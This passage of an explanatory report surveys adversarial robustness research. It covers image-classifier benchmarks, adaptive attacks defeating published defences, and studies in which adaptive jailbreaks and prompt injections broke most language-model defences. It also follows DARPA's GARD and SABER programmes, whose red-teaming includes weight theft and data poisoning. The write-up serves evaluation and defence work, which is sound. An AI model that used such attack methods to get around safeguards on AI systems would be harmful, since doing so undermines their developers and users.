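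Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically but maximise different loss functions, so a defence that hides the gradient of one may still reveal the gradient of the other. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random changes instead of gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four. The user has no settings to adjust, so a defence's inventor can't weaken the test by accident. According to the abstract of *RobustBench*, a large study with AutoAttack found almost every defence less robust than its original paper had reported.

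A fixed attack cannot adapt to a new defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which defences they accept. An entry must have usable gradients and must not use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the tricks behind the failures of 2018 and 2020, but also some legitimate defences. They would exclude GARD's vocoder with random noise, for example, even if it worked.

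Under these rules, defences on CIFAR-10 have improved, but slowly. The table shows each new record by year of publication, at the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. The DFOM values use RobustBench's undefended network, which scores 94.78 per cent normally and zero under attack.

| Year | Extra training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% | 0.46 |
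| 2019 | Yes | 89.7% | 59.5% | 0.63 |
| 2020 | Yes | 91.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 |
| 2021 | Yes | 92.2% | 66.6% | 0.70 |
| 2023 | Synthetic | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.75 |
| 2024 | Synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% | 0.78 |

A network from March 2021 reached a DFOM of 0.702, just above the Phase 2 target of 0.7, a few months after that phase was due to start. Nobody has come near the Phase 3 target of 0.95, which would require 90.0 per cent accuracy under attack.

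Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, set the 2024 record. Their result still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. Between late 2020 and 2024, the record rose by about 2 points a year. Even if that pace resumed, gaining the remaining 16 points would take about eight years.

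Most of the recent gains came with extra training images. Among entries that use no extra images, real or synthetic, the best in 2020 scored 57.1 per cent under attack and the best in 2024 scored 58.1. So researchers have made little progress in getting more robustness out of the same data.

Defences now reduce accuracy on ordinary images much less than they once did. The 2018 network scored 7.6 points below RobustBench's undefended one, and the 2024 leader scores only 1.1 points below it. But undefended classifiers have also improved, and Bunzel puts the best at 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. If N were 99.5 and P still zero, the leader's DFOM would be 0.74. The Phase 3 target would then require 94.5 per cent accuracy under attack, which is more than the leader achieves on ordinary images.

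Adaptive attacks still matter on the leaderboard. Some entries are add-ons that modify an existing robust network, and RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved against them:

| Add-on | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 leader | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
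| Neural ODE layer on the 2021 leader | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals. The neural ODE layer passes those signals through an equation that is supposed to pull disturbed values back to where they were. In all three cases, the add-on seemed to improve the network's robustness under AutoAttack, but a better-suited attack showed that it had slightly reduced it. For the neural ODE, the attacker only had to calculate input changes on the original network and use them against the network with the added layer.

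Bunzel's tally uses the AutoAttack figure of 75.3 per cent for MeanSparse, and so ranks it as the most robust model. With the corrected 73.1 per cent as the baseline, and N and P from the Madry paper, the highest possible DIBD rises from 1.28 to 1.32. A perfect new defence would then narrowly pass the Phase 1 target, which it would narrowly miss under the uncorrected figure.

Only four of the 98 robust entries have a best known accuracy more than 1 point below their AutoAttack score. One of the four is a k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent. The small number of such cases fits Croce and colleagues' view that AutoAttack is usually enough for the defences they admit, but it may also be small because nobody has tried very hard to break most of the other 94.

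### One small dataset and one kind of change

The leaderboard's trend is for thumbnails in ten classes, where an attacker may change every pixel slightly. Results are worse with more classes. In Bunzel's figures, robust models average 53.4 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has thumbnails of the same size in 100 classes. In both cases, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

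Making a network more robust to small pixel changes can also make it less robust to other kinds of image damage. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An undefended network classified 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored 22.0, 31.1 and 38.8 per cent. The one that scored 31.1 per cent was the record holder of 2019. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but poor accuracy in fog would matter for an outdoor camera.

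Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A sticker could still fool a network that resists such changes. The RobustBench trend therefore shows how far the field is from the Phase 3 target in the setting that researchers have studied most. Strong attacks had a much shorter history in GARD's patch, audio and video settings.

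### The same pattern in language models

Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. They mainly address jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party makes the model act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences of four types. For most of them, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, and none of the defences proved robust.

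Against two of the defences, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. If the attacks always worked on an undefended model, and a model never misbehaved when it was not under attack, the DFOM would fall from 0.99 to below 0.05.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. The participants beat the defences in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The rates for different defences are not directly comparable, because the researchers mostly evaluated each defence with its inventor's own test. The defences were well known and varied in design, but they were not a random sample.

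Nasr and colleagues think these defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Developers often reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have a direct interest in whether such defences work.

Calculating GARD's ratios requires a correct answer for each input, a limit on what the attacker may do and a model that stays the same between tests. Tests of image classifiers can meet all three conditions, but Rando and colleagues argue that tests of language models often meet none of them.

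There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless or useless to the attacker. A defence that filters answers with a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score because both judges make the same mistakes. It is no easier to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness. Refusing every request makes a model perfectly safe but useless, and no single accuracy figure shows how much usefulness is lost with a less extreme defence.

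Evaluators of language models also lack a strong automatic attack. Programs such as PGD find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but Rando and colleagues found that skilled people still did better than programs against language models. A measured success rate therefore depends on who tried and for how long. Developers of closed models may change them without announcing it, and then nobody can repeat the test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress, given that even the simple problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

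Government guidance is now moving towards AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them, focusing on agents. It is taking comments until 18 December and wants the taxonomy to provide a common language for later standards. In its notice, NIST promises methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences of those attacks". Managing consequences implies that some attacks will succeed, which is closer to Draper's view of an endless contest than to Siegelmann's hope of a system "incapable of being deceived".

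### Whether real attackers are this strong

Many practitioners doubt that such attackers exist outside research papers. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples, but one response was that the subject "looks futuristic". The paper attributes this partly to the abilities researchers assume attackers have. A thief trying to fool a shop camera is unlikely to have a copy of its model and cannot set the exact value of every pixel. MITRE's patches worked much less often in photographs than as digital images, which suggests that the practical danger can be much smaller.

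The objection has some merit when attackers cannot see the model. In the experience of Tramèr and colleagues, the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. A defence that fails completely against a white-box attacker, who can see the model, may therefore still stop many of the attacks a particular user will face. Someone who filters spam or sorts holiday photographs could reasonably choose such a defence over a robust model that is slower and less accurate.

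Keeping a detector secret does not reliably protect it. Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors without access to them, using copies trained on similar data. Detectors that had failed against a fully informed attacker failed again. An enemy army might not need a copy, since it could capture a drone carrying the model.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons for testing a model's robustness, and two of them bear on this objection. One is security. The likely harm depends on who the adversary is and what they want, and a programme that protects military systems has to assume a capable, well-funded adversary. The other is that robustness is a measure of how well a machine has learned its task, which matters even if nobody ever attacks it. Machines that outperform people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing after changes that would hardly affect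 a person, which suggests that they recognise things in a fundamentally different way.

There is also a practical reason to test a system against the strongest attack within some limit. Unlike accuracy under a weak attack, accuracy under the strongest one is a minimum for every other attack within that limit. An evaluator who doubts that attackers are so capable can report both figures and let users decide which is closer to their situation.

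Strong attackers may also become more common as attacks get cheaper. Experts had to study each defence in the 2020 review carefully to break it. In March 2025, an AI agent could try to break a published image defence for less than four dollars per attempt, though most attempts failed.

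## What the Pentagon and the research community took up

In March 2024, as GARD was winding down, Matt Turek of DARPA said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns. He added that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the whole department adopt AI. DefenseScoop, which quotes Turek on the transfer, does not name the tools, but other documents identify two, Armory and ART, which CDAO wanted for testing.

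"State of the art" only compares a defence with its rivals. Even the best image classifiers of 2024 still failed often under attack.

### What the office received

The best record of the transfer is Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, a memo from Armory's developers to the leaders of JATIC, CDAO's project for AI testing software. In 2023 the developers copied GARD's version of Armory and began reworking it for JATIC. They kept the copy on a closed server until CDAO decided how to handle open-source software. By the end of that year they planned to publish it as the next version of Armory, under the name armory-library. The transfer therefore began well before Turek announced it.

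CDAO's February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, list ART and Armory among 11 JATIC tools. IBM also worked with JATIC on HEART, a version of ART for military testers, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a selection of ART's methods with guides, examples and an application for people who write little code.

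None of these documents mentions the patch defences, perceptual training or voice-cleaning methods that GARD's university teams developed. CDAO may have received some of them too, since Turek spoke of "tools and capabilities", but the public evidence covers only the testing software.

The new Armory is narrower than the original in at least one way. The original could test defences against poisoning, but the description reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists poisoning as planned for future releases. Users could still calculate a DFOM from the N, P and M that a standard run produces, but the description mentions only common measures such as accuracy and precision.

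CDAO wanted testers with no background in machine learning to reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is a sensible aim for a department with few specialists, and such testers can show that an undefended model is fragile. Judging a defence is much harder, because testers who run a ready-made attack may pass a defence that an expert would break.

It is unclear how much the Pentagon has used the tools. The slides report wide interest in shared test software and invite government staff to download it, and CDAO had already helped several programmes with testing. But neither the slides nor the tools' own pages name a military system that anyone tested with Armory, ART or HEART. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, from a company that builds other tools for the project, still gives wider adoption across the department as a goal for JATIC's second phase. (CDAO itself has since changed its name. Soldier Systems Daily's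 *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the change to 18 November 2026.)

### What Draper counted as success

In 2023, a year before Turek's announcement, Bruce Draper described a different kind of success in an interview with the Open Source Initiative. He thought no defence would stay perfect, so he wanted a community that could replace defences quickly. Developers everywhere would build their systems with ART. When a new attack appeared, somebody in the community would write a defence, and everyone could install it at once because they all used the same interfaces. Testers would use Armory to measure how vulnerable a system was, and regulators and insurers could base decisions on the results.

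DARPA's involvement would end when its funding ran out in 2024. Draper said the agency tries to start something that can sustain itself, and he expected IBM to keep organising the work on ART and Two Six to do the same for Armory.

He acknowledged that the theory lagged behind the practice. Cryptographers can say roughly how much security a longer key adds, and he wanted an equivalent for machine learning. GARD had produced something similar in a few narrow cases, such as Levine and Feizi's guarantee against patch attacks, but nobody had a comparable rule for adversarial attacks in general.

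A DFOM of 0.95, one of the 2019 targets, describes how one defence performed against one set of attacks on the day of the test. If someone broke that defence a month later, the team would still have met its milestone, but Draper's community would have failed unless it soon had a replacement. The natural measure of his aim is how long users wait for a working defence after a new attack appears, and DARPA set no target for that. Draper also wanted testers to learn how much ordinary accuracy a system loses in exchange for robustness, which neither DFOM nor DIBD reflects.

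His approach comes from conventional software, where a supplier can fix a flaw by sending out a patch. Some defences work like that. A user can put a filter in front of a model in an afternoon, but adaptive attackers have often beaten filters. Adversarial training has held up better, but it requires the user to retrain the model. Shared interfaces make retraining easier to organise but do not remove its cost.

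### The community after 2024

The three main tools have fared very differently:

| Tool | Date of count | Downloads in a month | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | June 2026 | 27,716 | Newest release from July 2025 |
| Original Armory | About August 2025 | 227 | No changes in the preceding year |
| armory-library | About September 2025 | 61 | 73 changes by three people in the preceding year |

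Pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* puts total downloads of ART at 1.9 million. That figure includes automated traffic, such as servers that reinstall the library each time a developer changes a program, so the number of people who have downloaded it is certainly much smaller. Use seems steady. In May 2025, ClickPy's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counts differently, showed 33,000 downloads a month.

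GARD deserves only part of the credit, because IBM had released ART before the programme began. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better". DARPA partly funded ART, according to its PyPI page (*adversarial-robustness-toolbox*).

ART is also the only one of the three with a community resembling the one Draper wanted, but work on it has slowed. Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* counted contributors from 126 organisations in October 2026 but only three active maintainers with the right to approve changes. Half of all enquiries waited 30 days or more for a response. The foundation's automatic rating was "Active" for the project's life-cycle stage but only "Fair" for its health, mainly because of slow development. Beam (2026), another automatic tracker, found in May that nobody had changed the code since 13 November 2025 and classed the project as dying.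 Beam is deliberately harsh, and a mature library can need few changes, but ART was supposed to be the channel for new defences, which requires frequent releases.

New releases also reach users slowly. Almost a year after version 1.20.1 came out, 37 per cent of ART's downloads were still of older versions. ecosyste.ms listed armory-library as requiring exactly version 1.15.1 of ART, so Armory's users would not get defences added to ART later until somebody changed that requirement.

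releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw in ART, rated 9.8 out of 10, in versions up to 1.20.1, which was still the newest in June 2026. One component loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so an attacker's file could run code on the tester's computer. GARD excluded ordinary software flaws like this one, but it matters here because ART's users may be examining models they don't trust.

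Armory has hardly any visible outside community. The original had 227 monthly downloads, almost four times as many as its successor, even though a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms directs everyone outside GARD to the new version. Five people had opened the successor's 117 reported issues, and the three most active were among its developers. These counts exclude anyone who gets the software from JATIC's server, so use inside the Pentagon could be higher. But they suggest that the companies and test groups Draper hoped to attract have not publicly taken part.

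In May 2022 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, encouraged researchers to use Armory, ART, APRICOT and Google's course, and directed them to gardproject.org, the website meant to bring them together. Draper also recommended the site several times in his interview. It is not clear that anyone still maintains it. The original Armory lists gardproject.org as its home page, but armory-library has a separate site, and the text of DARPA's programme page lists the tools without mentioning gardproject.org.

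Even a thriving user community would not prove that anyone was safer. Someone who downloads ART may be attacking a model for a student project, checking a product before release or adding a defence to it, and download counts don't distinguish between these uses. Any defence they add may also be weak. The description of armory-library gives JPEG compression as its example, and a defence based on it gave almost no protection in Pintor and colleagues' adaptive test. The downloads are useful evidence that people test their models, since few did so before such tools were available for free, but only attacks on the defences can show whether they hold.

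### SABER and the battlefield

DARPA's next programme in this area funds attacks on military systems that rely on AI. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (March 2025), sets out a 24-month effort to build a red team for these systems. Asked whether it also wanted defences, DARPA answered in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER "is not interested in defense". The FAQ adds that the red team will share what it learns with the systems' builders.

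SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make drones fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. Other teams supply the systems, which already exist.

Besides putting up a poster, the red team may alter the surroundings, jam or deceive a sensor, break into the database of training images, or steal the model's weights and use them to design a better adversarial patch. The attack must work through the AI, so the team may hack into the vehicle and change the model's weights to make the vehicle steer badly, but it may not hack the steering directly.

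According to the solicitation, the attackers start with no passwords and no copy of the model. But in later answers DARPA promises experiments with several levels of access, from full knowledge to none. The red team also has to deal with several sensors at once. A patch that fools the ground vehicle's camera may have no effect if the vehicle's lidar still detects the way ahead.

DARPA scores the red team with a measure called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

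ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If an attack slows a vehicle from an average of 20 km/h to 16, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A quick, cheap and damaging attack makes the sum small and the score high. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the score should be 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it in the next three experiments, respectively.

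Like GARD's ratios, this one can reward things its designers may not have had in mind. Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.9 and C = 0.7. The average is 0.8 and the score 1.25, so the last target is 1.75. The red team can reach it by cutting T to 0.5 and C to 0.4 without changing the vehicle's speed. If T and C stay the same, it has to slow the vehicle to about 11 per cent of its normal speed. Both results count as a 40 per cent improvement, but they have very different implications for a soldier who depends on the vehicle. The baseline matters here too, because a red team that does badly in the first experiment has more room to improve.

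The first public version of the formula had a worse problem. The programme manager's slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), give the drones' mission failure rate as the numerator of P. Taken literally, this definition means that more failures would raise P and lower the red team's score. The solicitation's wording avoids this problem.

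### What changed from GARD

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Defences, theory and a testbed | A red team and its tools |
| What it tests | Models, on civilian data | Whole vehicles and drones built for military use |
| Attacks | Published ones | New ones, including hacking and electronic warfare |
| A good score means | The defence recovers more accuracy | The attack does more damage, or takes less time or money |
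| Results | Open | Partly secret, with DARPA's approval needed to publish |

SABER allows new attacks, which GARD banned, and its measures of speed and mission success are closer to what a commander cares about than accuracy on a set of photographs. But it loses some of GARD's independence, because the government team that designs, runs and evaluates the exercises also carries out the attacks, and so helps to evaluate its own work. ARTE also does not include M, so it can show that an attack hurts a system, but not how much a particular defence would help.

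DARPA does not attribute the change to lessons from GARD. Its answers to bidders, Bastian's slides and the solicitation's account of earlier research do not mention the programme. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA's announcement of SABER, does not mention it either. In the announcement, DARPA complains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they control the data and can see inside the model. In the solicitation, it treats such results as an upper bound on what an enemy could do and leaves open how close a real attack would come.

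Much of that criticism applies to GARD, since most of Armory's attacks are digital. GARD also tested models, and in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". On one of his slides, he claims that no adequate tools exist for red-teaming AI in operational conditions, and credits ART's documentation for a picture. CDAO had listed the same gap in February 2024, in the slides presenting ART and Armory.

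GARD was basic research and excluded military systems from the start, so it could not have answered SABER's question. SABER therefore doesn't show that DARPA considered GARD a failure. Around the time DARPA released GARD's tools, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related programme would deal with the military more specifically. The report came three years before SABER and may refer to a different programme, but it suggests that DARPA always expected separate work on military systems.

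Still, a year after Turek's announcement, DARPA's web page for SABER described the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown", which limits what the transfer to CDAO can have achieved. According to SIGNAL Media, Bastian said the Army office that usually plays the enemy in tests had never done so "from a counter-AI perspective". That office is one of SABER's intended users, along with DOT&E and US Cyber Command.

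SABER started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) did not report BAE's $3.9 million contract until February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the ground vehicle exercise should have started in June 2026 and should run until February 2027. DARPA does not seem to have published any results, and because much of the work is secret, it may never publish the most important ones.
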